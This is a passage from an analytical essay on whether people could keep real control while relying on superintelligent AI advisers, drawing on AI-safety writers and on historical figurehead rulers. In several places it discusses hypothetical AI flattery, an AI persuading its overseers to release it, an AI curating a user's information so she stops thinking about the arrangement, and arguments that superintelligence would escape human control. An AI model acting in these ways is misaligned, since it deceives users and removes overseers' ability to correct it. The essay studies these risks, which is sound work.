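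Davidson describes a commercial version of the same worry. Developers might stop offering truthful AI on some topics because it made them look bad and customers preferred flattery. Eventually even the developers' own staff might have no truthful AI to consult. He finds the story coherent but doubts it would go that far, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. In the comments, though, he appears to concede that advisers might give too little warning of a *relative* loss of power, which leaves people alive and comfortable but in a much worse future than they could have had. This concession is important here because the prime minister's problem is a relative loss, and a warning of that is easier to miss than a warning of imminent death.

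### A pandemic with trusted advisers

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, is more hopeful about ordinary politics. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he uses the example of COVID-19 to argue that AI advisers whom people had good reason to trust would greatly improve how societies govern themselves.

Experts knew before 2020 that pandemics recur and that a coronavirus might well cause the next one. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion, and thinks that prevention would have justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year, or even $100 billion. If a pandemic on that scale has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. With better surveillance, hospitals in Wuhan would have identified the new pathogen sooner. Local officials may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. An adviser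 that told them what served the country's objectives would have given them cover for raising the alarm, and national leaders would have had their own forecast of how an uncontrolled outbreak would affect the party's reputation.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test for the virus and meanwhile prevented others from testing. Shulman's adviser would have shown the country's leaders how this could hurt them at the next election, and which objections to overrule. It would have told them to spend at least ten times as much on producing vaccines in advance and to allow challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It would also have predicted which committees would delay those trials. Shulman estimates that European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

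Many of these failures came from fear of blame. A politician who pays for a vaccine that turns out not to work looks foolish, and she gets less credit than she deserves for one that does. Shulman imagines a public adviser, "HonestGPT", that everybody knows to be accurate. A politician who followed its advice could cite it if things went wrong, and one who defied it and failed would look much worse than she would today. Ignoring good advice would come to look like malpractice, which Shulman accepts as part of how the advice would influence decisions.

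His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge. An opposition party might ask its own advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that such tactics work only when voters blame the wrong people. He said voters could ask their advisers which party would leave them better off in four years, by their own standards. If even 5% of them switched parties because of the answer, politicians would have a strong reason to govern well.

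Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, is less confident that officials would ask the right questions. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he imagines half of the relevant officials asking their AIs how to avoid outlawing COVID tests, and the other half asking how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment. Testing might well remain illegal, even though every AI had done what its user wanted.

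Shulman's example also works well because most people's aims aligned. By his account, faster vaccines would have saved lives, ended lockdowns sooner and helped the president's campaign. Aims conflicted in other pandemic decisions, and Britain's experience shows how advice can suffer when they do. The UK's public inquiry concluded that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, gave less effective advice because ministers told it little about their overall objectives (findings reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). Graham Medley, who chaired SAGE's modelling subgroup, told the inquiry that the government would not say what it would count as a successful outcome. According to openDemocracy, he said this was a particular problem for modellers because "we cannot make a policy-neutral model".

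During the Covid-19 pandemic, UK ministers said they were "following the science". A statement submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) calls this mantra unhelpful to the extent that it hides the fact that elected politicians have to balance competing considerations. So ministers had the right to set the goals but did not use it on some important questions.

Better advice would still have helped. The BBC reports that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading. But according to the inquiry's announcement of its findings, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, all four UK governments had clear and compelling advice to impose the March 2020 lockdown, and they were in that position because they had failed to act promptly.

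A superintelligence in SAGE's place could estimate ministers' objectives from speeches, polling and past votes, so ministers would not need to state them. Its advice would be better than SAGE's as a result, and ministers would then have even less reason to work out what they wanted.

The pressure not to look negligent has a similar effect. Krook's argument in the last section depended on institutions that penalise people for refusing advice, and Shulman's public adviser would create such a penalty. A minister could still defend herself by saying that she believed the forecast but had different priorities, for instance that she kept the schools open despite the harm it predicted. That defence is much easier to make if the adviser publishes a forecast for each option and leaves her to weigh them. If it publishes a single recommendation, voters will find it hard to tell a minister with different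 values from one who thinks she knows better than the adviser.

### Alice, who cannot follow her company's work

*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay from the Substack *Working Through AI*, describes how someone might set goals for work she cannot follow. Alice runs a company that maintains a superintelligence called SuperMind, and her assistant, Bob, is a copy of it. She cannot understand the details of the company's research, but the essay still describes her as meaningfully in control. The scenario is meant as something to aim for, and it assumes people have solved the technical and political problems along the way.

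To keep control, Alice has to discuss the work in terms of how it affects things she already cares about. She can often judge those effects without knowing how the work was done, just as a shopper can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one. When she can't judge a result so easily, she and Bob have to reshape the problem until she can. The essay illustrates the opposite approach with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The clients want more customers and more brand loyalty, but instead of discussing that, they insist on an impossible way of getting it.

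Bob spends the night preparing immersive models of the company's work, which he can alter as Alice asks questions. AIs built by another company check his plans and probe his intentions. Bob tries out the presentation on Charlie, a human whose job is to talk to important AIs and give them feedback. After a few hours of questions, Alice and Bob settle on some key decisions for her to make, and she thinks about them over lunch.

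A human-led international institution sets the laws and values that nearly all powerful AIs learn in training. The AIs seek good feedback from people, and developers have trained them not to get it by making people more predictable. If people tell an AI to stop doing something, it stops, even when it is highly confident that they want it to continue. This is a much stronger safeguard than a goal that people set once and never revise.

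Even in the essay's account, Alice could stop trying and the AIs would run everything well for a long time. If everyone in her position did that, the system would eventually fail, perhaps because people had gradually become irrelevant. Bob is supposed to help prevent this by getting annoyed when she ignores his demonstrations, and he might even lodge a complaint. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the better a subordinate gets, the less reason the principal has to inform herself, so somebody has to push her. But an adviser that simply did what Alice wanted would let her take the morning off. Her control depends partly on rules that other people have imposed on Bob, and on how firmly they hold her to her job.

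She also depends on AIs to tell her whether a decision is missing from the list. Charlie provides little check on this because the AIs can nearly always predict what he will say. The essay acknowledges that he could not catch a superintelligence in a deception. His approval is meant to keep the AIs' values anchored to people as the world changes.

### Ends that people find by choosing means

Suppose in the next pandemic a minister tells her adviser to keep deaths low and schools open as far as possible. One plan closes schools for ten weeks and leads to 4,000 deaths. Another closes them for two weeks and leads to 5,000. The adviser might forecast both results perfectly and still not know which plan she wants. If deaths and schooling are all that matter, the answer depends on whether keeping the country's schools open for a week is worth more than 125 lives, and she has probably never thought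 about that.

She could look at the two plans and choose, but she would then be finding out what her goal is by choosing between means, so she could not delegate the means and still set the goal herself. If the adviser estimates her answer instead, the outcome still depends on what she is like, but she has not decided anything. A budget with thirty aims involves at least 29 such rates of exchange between aims, and they change with circumstances, since a tenth week of closure probably does more harm than the first. A good adviser would presumably bring her the few that matter most, but it would then be deciding which of her own values she needed to be consulted about.

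People's goals also conflict. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) describes a person or a group as a set of parts that share a picture of the world but have different goals, together with a procedure that turns those goals into actions. "What the user wants" could then mean what the procedure produces, what the parts want, or what a better procedure would produce. For an AI advising a cabinet, these would mean following the cabinet's vote, satisfying each minister, or replacing the vote with a fairer bargain.

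Kulveit and Hadshar give an example of how each of the first two can go wrong. A user asks an AI to make him more productive at work. The AI obeys, but it damages the rest of what he values by making him care less about his friends, his family and art. Another user asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The AI simulates years of her private reflection, concludes that, deep down, she wants to leave him, and books somewhere horrible so that they will quarrel.

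A commenter on the essay proposed that AI should do what people say and avoid damage, without guessing at their values. That would prevent the ruined holiday, but someone would still have to decide what counts as damage. Another commenter asked whether demolishing neighbourhoods to make way for cars had been damage or progress.

Byrnes thinks conflicts like these undermine Greenblatt's argument about warnings. He proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI made to satisfy people's preferences will not supply wisdom that they lack. Someone may want to keep her power but also to avoid causing trouble or thinking too hard about a cherished belief. An adviser that respects the second wish has not disobeyed her, even if she ends up powerless. When two wishes conflict, the adviser can also influence which one wins by making one consequence more vivid than the other.

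Developers could build advisers that favour the wishes people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes observes that the wisdom would then come from the developers, who would have decided which of a user's preferences count. The user might be better off, but the adviser would be changing her by design, and she would have less control than the argument about setting goals assumes.

Some goals cannot be separated from the means of reaching them. A country that wants to govern itself, for example, does not get what it wants if an adviser governs it, however well. Davidson grants that a person's idea of a good future might involve actual people working out together what to do. AI successors could simulate that discussion and carry out its conclusions, but most of the value might still be missing.

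### Formal power and captured wants

In a reply to Davidson in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit expects people to lose power even if AI systems do what their developers want and resolve conflicts among those wants tolerably well.

One of Kulveit's objections is that formal power can stop being real power. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a good deal of say over the taxes and could use the money. The authority still carries the monarch's title, but the king now has little say over the taxes or how the money is used. Kulveit thinks institutions could likewise collect income in people's names while those people have hardly any influence over how it is raised or spent. This would undercut Greenblatt's test of who gets to spend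 the profits.

Kulveit adds that property depends on a state to enforce it, so people who live on capital or redistributed taxes would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

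Davidson replied to the point about formal power by asking why officials would let a government's AI bypass them to serve the state, and why they wouldn't see the danger and change its goals. Kulveit thinks this depends on whom government AI serves in the first place. Another commenter objected that kings lost their powers largely through war, revolution and the fear of both. This weakens the comparison, since an aligned adviser threatens nobody with war or revolution. The tax example still shows that an office can keep its title and ceremonies for centuries after its holder has stopped deciding anything.

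Kulveit's other objection is that customers get many of their preferences from culture. He was replying to Davidson's argument that wealthy humans would keep control of culture, even if AI produced all of it, because they would be the customers. Kulveit gave the example of Elon Musk, the world's richest person. He said that anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as wealthy as their owners. Kulveit also believes that some of the ideas Musk has taken up are bad for Musk himself.

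Davidson answered that such ideas have generally reduced Musk's influence, and that Musk remains exceptionally productive. He argued that an idea that left Musk addicted to his phone would not spread, because people copy those who are visibly doing well. He added that humans would own the AI systems that made the culture.

This answer applies to ideas that make people lose power, but not to an idea that makes its holder richer and less happy, or one that changes only what he spends his money on. Ownership may not help much either. As the person replying for Kulveit noted, people already produce clickbait for money, and companies would compete to make whatever attracted the most attention. The owners would control their companies but would not have chosen the resulting ideas.

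People might also ask AI to keep their wants from changing. Shulman describes someone who notices that honest AI tends to weaken her religious or political commitments. She asks her own AI to protect them by managing what she reads and whom she talks to. The AI obeys, and an early step might be to keep her from thinking about the arrangement. Shulman takes this possibility seriously, though his best guess is that AI will do much more to help people find the truth than to hide it from them. The woman made the request herself, and choosing her own goals is supposed to keep her in charge, but this choice would leave her much less able to choose differently later.

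### The owner, the minister and Alice

The four tests give different results for the owner, who has the property and AI agents that Greenblatt and Davidson describe, and the minister, who has Shulman's public adviser.

| Test | Owner | Minister | Alice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | Passes on how he spends the money, and fails on how his agents make it | Passes where she has worked out what she wants; elsewhere the adviser is guessing | Passes for effects she can recognise |
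| Understanding | Knows what he owns, and little about what his companies do | Passes if she gets a forecast for each option | Passes in outline, after hours of teaching |
| Refusal | Passes while the state enforces his property rights | Weak, because a failed override may end her career | Passes: the AIs stop when people tell them to |
| Independence | Doubtful, since the culture he consumes shapes what he buys | Doubtful, since the adviser also informs the voters she answers to | Partly protected by how developers trained the AIs, though AI controls most of what she hears |

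Alice does best, and her arrangements are the most demanding, including hours of daily instruction and an international body that supervises her assistant. The owner needs much less and could pass two of the tests while asleep, which is roughly the situation in Davidson's bunker. Setting goals can therefore keep someone in control, but the versions that require little of people don't protect much beyond their ability to spend.

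Independence is doubtful for all of them, and a more obedient adviser would not help. If anything, it would make the problem more serious, because an adviser that reliably carries out people's wishes also carries out the wishes that someone else gave them. In the drought example, anyone who could change the prime minister's mind about the rivers would gain as much from her adviser's skill as she did.

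Most people would not be owners, ministers or chief executives. According to the essay about Alice, the vast majority would live far less consequential lives than hers. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, which would help citizens understand and object to what a government was doing. But in the comments on Mowshowitz's post about the paper, a co-author argued that even fully aligned representatives might not solve important collective action problems in people's favour. Davidson sees a related difficulty with voting. If a majority preferred comforting falsehoods, the people who had asked for the truth could keep their own share of the world's wealth but lose every vote on what to do with the rest.

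## Enhancing people, accepting guardianship, or not building superintelligence

People who govern by setting goals still have ordinary brains, far slower than the AI systems that work for them. Many writers doubt this arrangement would last. Some want to enhance people so they can keep up, others would let AI run the world as long as people lived well in it, and others think nobody should build superintelligence.

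### Buterin's case for merging with AI

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for enhancing people in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks the arrangement in Star Trek, where starship computers take orders from a human crew, could only be a transition stage. After perhaps a decade, the computers would run the ships by themselves, without large hallways or artificial gravity.

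Buterin has two reasons. First, a human commander would be less intelligent than the machine and have less information, so civilisations whose humans left decisions to machines would outperform those whose humans insisted on control. Second, the machine might persuade people to release it from their control. Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and guesses that they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. This second reason applies only if alignment fails, because an aligned adviser would not try to free itself. The argument about competition applies to aligned advisers too.

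Buterin does not expect a balance among many rival AIs to solve the problem. Ethereum's community has deliberately worked to stop any one program from dominating the network, and the leading program's share fell from above 70% to below 45%. He thinks nobody could restore such a balance among AIs once they were more powerful than people. He also says humans would be pets even if the balance held.

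His remedy starts with ordinary software, such as drawing tools in which the artist and the AI revise a draft together. But he expects that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that people operating tools by hand could not compete with it. He therefore wants brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine and could cut the delay between them from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps would improve the brain biologically and perhaps upload minds to run on computers. He also argues that human feedback at every step would make AI safer, because people would have less reason to leave high-level planning to the machine.

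In a March talk, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), Buterin said that people want their actions to matter and don't want only to consume. He called for AI that works as "a bicycle for the mind", and for rules about when an agent must get confirmation from a human or an independent model. A month earlier, he had criticised a developer who described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, and warned of an irreversible anti-human outcome as AI became more powerful.

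One proposal in the March talk would lengthen that distance. Large groups cannot easily make decisions that depend on secrets, because too many people would learn them. Buterin suggests giving each member an AI "shadow" that would see the secrets inside a sealed computation and reveal only its decision. If a parliament voted this way on a military operation, the result might depend closely on what its members cared about. But no member could find out why her shadow voted as it did, so she would fail the understanding test on that vote.

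### What brain implants can do

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people had received its device, and in January 2026 that 21 people were in its trials. The participants have severe paralysis or similar conditions and use the device to control a computer by thought. The first participant controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, while Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 with a mouse.

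Interfaces for speech are also improving. In 2023, Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported decoding 62 words per minute from the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Ordinary conversation is about 160 words per minute. In 2025, another Stanford-led team decoded sentences that people had only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy.

These are great achievements in medicine, but they restore abilities that most people already have. It is also unclear how much a better connection would improve anyone's abilities. In a 2025 paper in *Neuron*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits per second, even in people whose hands and voices work normally. If they are right, the main limit on speed is the brain itself.

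By Buterin's own figure, such an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, so a one-second delay gives it the equivalent of 17 minutes to think. An interface that cut the delay to ten milliseconds would reduce this to ten seconds. But if the prime minister needs a minute to consider a question, the AI gets the equivalent of nearly 17 hours, whichever interface she uses.

Today's devices also mostly carry information out of the brain. To understand a four-thousand-page treaty, the prime minister would need a device that carries information in, and no implant can yet give anyone that understanding.

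### Whether a merged mind would be in control

Even if engineers solved all these problems and joined the prime minister to a machine that did nearly all of the thinking, she might not regain control.

The arithmetic of overriding an adviser also applies to a mind that merges a person with a machine. Suppose the machine part has the adviser's 99% accuracy and the biological part has the user's 70%. If the merged mind knows only these figures and the two answers, it should side with the machine part whenever they disagree. The biological part would never change the answer, only the mind's confidence in it, which would be 99.6% when the parts agreed and 97.7% when they disagreed. On questions of fact, merging therefore gives the human part no more say than taking advice did. The human part could still supply what the user cares about, but she can also do that without an implant, by setting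 goals.

Merging could make things worse. When a separate adviser recommends closing a hospital, the prime minister knows that the idea came from the adviser. In a merged mind, the idea might just occur to her. She would have no separate recommendation to refuse, and she could not easily tell which wishes were hers before the machine part influenced them. One could reply that the machine part is now part of her, so its wishes are hers too. She could test this reply by disconnecting for a week and reviewing her decisions. If she could no longer follow them or see why she had wanted them, the biological part was probably contributing very little.

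Uploading avoids some of these problems. A copy of the prime minister running a thousand times faster would not be slowed by a biological brain, and it could read every page of the treaty. But it would still have a human kind of mind, and some problems might remain beyond it even with more time. To match a superintelligence, the copy would have to redesign itself many times, and the result might be as different from the original prime minister as her adviser was. If the copy understood and approved of each change, it might regard the process as growing up, but someone else might say that the prime minister had been slowly replaced.

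Buterin's argument about competition also counts against the brain-computer interfaces he proposes. If a civilisation falls behind by waiting for human commanders, an enhanced person should fall behind by waiting for her biological brain. He wants human feedback at each step of a decision, but competitors would cut that step to save time. His argument therefore favours uploading over interfaces, and uploading is much further from anything that exists.

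Other people would remain unaugmented, by choice or because they could not get the technology. Buterin acknowledges the worry that enhancement is irreversible and may give powerful people further advantages. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role, and he notes that a divide between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists, since some people cannot use ChatGPT. But a citizen without ChatGPT can still read a law that a legislator drafted with it and argue with him about it. Against a legislature of superintelligent people, she would be as badly outmatched as the prime minister is by her adviser. She would also be worse off than the prime minister in one respect, because the legislators would have their own interests and nobody would have aligned those interests with hers.

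So enhancement might keep people in control who stop being unaugmented. It offers much less to those who don't.

### Living well under guardians

While writing his essay, Buterin asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligence that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in Iain Banks's novels. Its humans are only slightly enhanced. They have endless entertainment and no serious health problems, and they can live indefinitely, though most choose to live for about 400 years. Superintelligent AIs called Minds are in charge.

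Buterin dislikes the Culture because he thinks its humans are pawns. He quotes Gavin Leech's essay *Against the Culture*, in which Leech observes that when a human in the books seems to be doing something large and serious, an AI is nearly always behind it. The Culture's machines could do almost any human project better. A climber who wants real danger can order a Mind not to catch her if she falls, or delete her mind's backup, and anyone can leave the Culture. Leech also suspects that only a few people would give up the Culture's comforts in order to be needed.

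This last point is the start of a good defence of guardianship. An ordinary voter in a country of 50 million has almost no individual influence over its government, so she would lose very little power by moving to the Culture. She would gain health, safety and centuries of life. A person can understand what control means and still value these well above having a vote.

But voters together can dismiss a government that treats them badly, whereas the Culture's humans can't dismiss the Minds. Under guardianship, people depend on having chosen good guardians and on those guardians staying good. The right to leave offers some protection if there is somewhere else to go and the guardians keep letting people go.

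Guardians could also leave people room to run their own lives, an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, explores in his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. He notes that courts follow precedent even when a fresh judgment might be better in a particular case, because predictable law lets people plan. A superintelligence might similarly improve the background rules of the world without steering each person towards the best available result. For example, it could make fatal accidents impossible but otherwise let people choose badly and live with the consequences. Their lives would then depend on their own choices, unlike the life of someone with a whispering earring.

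This works better for individuals than for governments. Somebody has to write the background rules, and that is the most important collective decision. If the AI writes them, people have private freedom but no public authority. The guardian must also decide how badly a government may fail before it intervenes. Suppose it would step in to prevent a drought that would kill 100,000 people, but not one that would kill 100. The prime minister would then govern in the ordinary sense as long as her mistakes stayed small. A more protective guardian might set the limit at ten deaths, which would leave fewer decisions under her control.

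### Whether sharing control would be a loss

Some people go further and say that peaceful human disempowerment would not necessarily be bad, because AIs might deserve a share in controlling the future. In an online discussion, one defender of this view compares AIs to human children, who also take over from the people before them. The defender says that some eighteenth-century aristocrats benefited from industrial reform and came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance. On this view, people who feel that losing control would be a disaster may be showing loyalty to their species, as aristocrats were loyal to their class.

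A critic asked whether the writer was capitulating in advance to whoever takes over. People who change their values to suit the winner will be happy with the result, but they could be happy with any result that way. The critic was more interested in whether the winners would care about humans.

The case for sharing power with AIs is strongest when it rests on facts about the AIs rather than on a change in people's values. If some AIs have experiences and interests, denying them a say is unjust, just as it was unjust to deny peasants a say. That would be a reason to share power even with AIs that could not seize it. If AIs have neither experiences nor interests, nobody benefits from the power humans give up. The prime minister's adviser is an awkward case even if it has interests, because its main wish is to give her what she wants. It would presumably hand back any power she gave it, unless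 she wanted the adviser to keep it.

The argument also leaves open how large a share of the votes AIs should get. Justice might require giving them some votes, but it would not obviously require giving them all the votes. It also would not obviously require deferring to them because they are clever, since people don't usually think brilliant citizens should get more votes than others.

### Devoted caretakers and a fungus

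Guardianship assumes that good guardians would know what good care is. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tests this assumption with seven imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants on the ants' own terms.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease kills whole colonies, the humans carry on with their tasks, because nobody ever wanted them to study disease. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They farm anteaters across much of the land and drop them next to the colonies so that they have more to kill. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants never learn why this happens, because they cannot conceive of an anteater farm.

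Several other memoirs limit the humans to prevent such things, and ants die as a result. One group of humans may only give information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection, and a fungus kills the ants. Another group may act only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, so many colonies still collapse.

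The last two memoirs are about better guardians. In one, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories that defend it, while the ants remain on Earth and never learn what a planet is. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants who understood such options would no longer be the same creatures. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own theory of what is good for them.

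This is a serious problem for guardianship, because there has to be a standard for judging whether people are "well looked after". Conitzer notes that if there are objective facts about right and wrong, people might feel safer leaving things to a superintelligence, because it would probably discover those facts more reliably than people would. But the facts might be unwelcome. Conitzer imagines learning that it is right to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with lizards.

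People may not be like ants, however. Unlike an ant, a minister can learn in a minute what an antifungal does, even if she never understands the chemistry. Conitzer considers whether humans could follow anything important given enough help, and is not convinced. A century after physicists developed quantum mechanics, they still have little intuitive grasp of it. But governments regulate lasers and computer chips competently without any such grasp. The prime minister would be in the ants' position only if nobody could explain to her what consequences some options would have, rather than just how those options work.

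### The case against building it

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* gives three arguments that a superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it the way a tool does. The first is that controlling a superintelligence is a contest that people would lose, because the superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy. The second, which underlies the story of the slow chief executive, is that the gap in speed and depth of thought would defeat human control even with perfect alignment. The third is that the conditions in which companies develop AI would undermine any controls that were possible, because developers race each other, economic pressure pushes people to delegate, and systems might spread by themselves.

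If the adviser is aligned, the contest disappears, but the other two arguments remain. The drought example is a problem for the argument about the gap, because the AI clearly granted the prime minister power when it almost quintupled the effect of her choice between farms and rivers. Aguirre is more convincing about cases where she cannot name her goals in advance, or where the company of AIs working for her has moved on before she finishes thinking.

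Aguirre concludes that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because it would only determine who introduced an uncontrollable power into the world. *Control Inversion* does not recommend a particular policy, and it allows that people might in theory build a controllable superintelligence from formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to behave as specified. To do so, developers would have to expand its abilities gradually and reverse nearly all of their current priorities.

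The usual objection to not building superintelligence is that somebody else will build it. Buterin wrote in 2023 that only a world government able to find every small group with a few computer chips could prevent this. By 2026 the objection had become the basis for a strategy. Scott Alexander, who wrote the earring story, opposed a policy known as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), under which worried employees of AI companies would resign and explain their fears to governments and the press. As Buterin recounts in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Alexander wanted to keep open a "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander still supports a global pause. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz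 (2026) sides with those who want to stop, but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they may first appear.

Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to openly racing for dominance. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he doubts several of the plan's premises, including that a front-runner could keep control during a high-pressure race. If several groups adopted the plan, they would race each other, each claiming to protect the public. Decisions about AI would fall to a small circle of executives, advisers and officials. He would rather spread defensive technology widely and physically divide the weights of powerful models (the numbers that determine how they behave) between jurisdictions, so that no organisation held a complete set.

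Plan C also does not answer Aguirre's argument. The plan is about who should build superintelligence, and a careful company might well be a better builder than a careless one. But if even an aligned superintelligence would leave its owner with nothing important to decide, building it first would not preserve human control, and the careful company's best hope would be to choose good guardians.

Not building superintelligence has drawbacks too. The prime minister would keep all of her present control, but she would have to face droughts and pandemics without its help, and might mishandle them. Buterin, who is uneasy about slowing technology down, thinks that even a decade's delay to progress in general would do enormous harm. Yet when he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather let a single body monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone, most respondents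 chose delay in all nine. His followers aren't a representative sample of the public, but they preferred delay whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also asked the leading companies to improve their models more slowly, which would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed and that the White House pushed back.

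A ban might not last either. If somebody had a 2% chance each year of building superintelligence despite the ban, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. At 5% a year, the chance would be 8%. Such a ban would be useful mainly for the extra time it gave people, and enhancement is the proposal that most needs that time. In early 2026, at most a few dozen people had Neuralink's implants, while the AI Futures Project thinks AI may outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Unless something delays superintelligence, enhancement will probably come too late for people to control it.

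## What history shows about rulers who relied on advisers

If superintelligence arrives before human enhancement does, people with ordinary brains will have to govern with advisers far abler than themselves. Hereditary rulers have faced a milder version of this problem. They inherited power regardless of ability, and many spent their lives among people who knew more about government than they did. Some became figureheads, while others kept the final say for decades. Comparing these cases requires knowing who actually made the decisions, whether the ruler could dismiss the adviser, and how the arrangement ended.

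### Rulers who kept only the title

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century to the eighth. According to Einhard's *Life of Charlemagne*, by the end the king had little left except his name, his long hair and his beard. His chief officer, the mayor of the palace, ran everything at home and abroad. The king received ambassadors, but gave them answers that others had suggested to him or forced on him. He owned one country house with a small income, and otherwise lived on whatever the mayor chose to allow him.

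The king could not dismiss the mayor of the palace, whose office had become almost hereditary. Charles Martel, who inherited it from his father, did not replace the king who died in 737, and the Franks had no king for about six years. Charles's sons then put Childeric III on the throne, so by then the officials were choosing the ruler. In 751 one of the sons, Pepin, took the throne himself and sent Childeric to a monastery. The *Royal Frankish Annals*, a chronicle connected with Charlemagne's court, report that Pepin first asked Pope Zachary whether it was good for the Franks to have kings without royal power. Zachary answered that the man with the power should also have the title.

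Both accounts come from the winning side. Charlemagne was Pepin's son, and Einhard, who wrote between 814 and 830, admits in his preface that Charlemagne had looked after him since childhood. If the last Merovingians had been real kings, Pepin would have been a usurper, so Einhard had good reason to make them look ridiculous. Court records suggest the decline came later than he implies. Childebert III, who reigned until 711, still judged lawsuits and sometimes ruled against the mayor's family. But the kingdom managed without a king for six years, so it cannot have depended on one for much.

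Besides advising the kings, the mayors commanded armies and controlled land and appointments. The kings lost power to people who already had the means to govern without them, which is different from losing it by following good advice.

In Japan, leaders of the Fujiwara family gained control of the emperors mainly by becoming their grandfathers. Fujiwara women married emperors, and their sons grew up in Fujiwara households, came to the throne young and often abdicated early. In 858 Fujiwara no Yoshifusa put his eight-year-old grandson on the throne and governed for him. His successors created a second kind of regency so they could keep governing after an emperor grew up.

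An adult emperor could resist his regent, but doing so could disrupt the government. In 887 Emperor Uda appointed Yoshifusa's heir, Mototsune, as regent, in a document that Mototsune read as offering an honour without any powers. Mototsune stopped handling government business for months, until Uda gave in and withdrew the document. Uda had the right to word his decrees as he liked, but he could not run the government without his regent, so by the refusal test he had very little control. When Mototsune died in 891, Uda appointed no new regent and promoted a scholar from outside the family, Sugawara no Michizane. The Fujiwara got Michizane exiled ten years later, after Uda had abdicated.

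The regents' power declined after 1068, when Emperor Go-Sanjō came to the throne. His mother was not a Fujiwara, and he set up an office to examine the title deeds of great estates, including theirs. His son Shirakawa abdicated and governed from retirement for about forty years. In *Insei* (1976), the historian G. Cameron Hurst argues that the imperial family recovered by organising itself as the Fujiwara had, with its own household, lands and followers. Real authority returned to the family, though usually not to the reigning emperor.

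The Fujiwara regents never took the throne, and the same imperial dynasty still reigns. A ruler's family can evidently hold an office without power for generations, and may later regain some of that power. But the regents' method suggests a weakness in the independence test, because they had brought up the emperor and so did not need to overrule him. A prime minister who had learned her political views from her adviser as a schoolgirl would be in a similar position.

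### Rulers who kept the last word

Louis XIII of France kept the power to dismiss Cardinal Richelieu, his chief minister from 1624 to 1642, although popular fiction has portrayed the king as a puppet. In November 1630 the king's mother, Marie de' Medici, demanded that he dismiss Richelieu, and the court believed that she had won. The next day Louis backed his minister, and his mother eventually went into exile. Richelieu would have lost office if the king had decided differently, and he seems to have known it. He is said to have remarked that the few square feet of the king's study gave him more trouble than all the battlefields of Europe. The historian A. Lloyd Moote, in *Louis XIII, the Just* (1989), treats the king as an active partner in the government.

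Louis XIV became king at the age of four, and for most of his youth his mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him. Mazarin died in March 1661. The next day the king, now 22, told his ministers that he would have no chief minister and that they should sign nothing without his orders. In September he had Nicolas Fouquet, the powerful head of the royal finances, arrested. In the memoirs he prepared for his son, he explained that he divided his confidence among several ministers so that nobody had all of it. He also spent hours a day on government work for the next 54 years.

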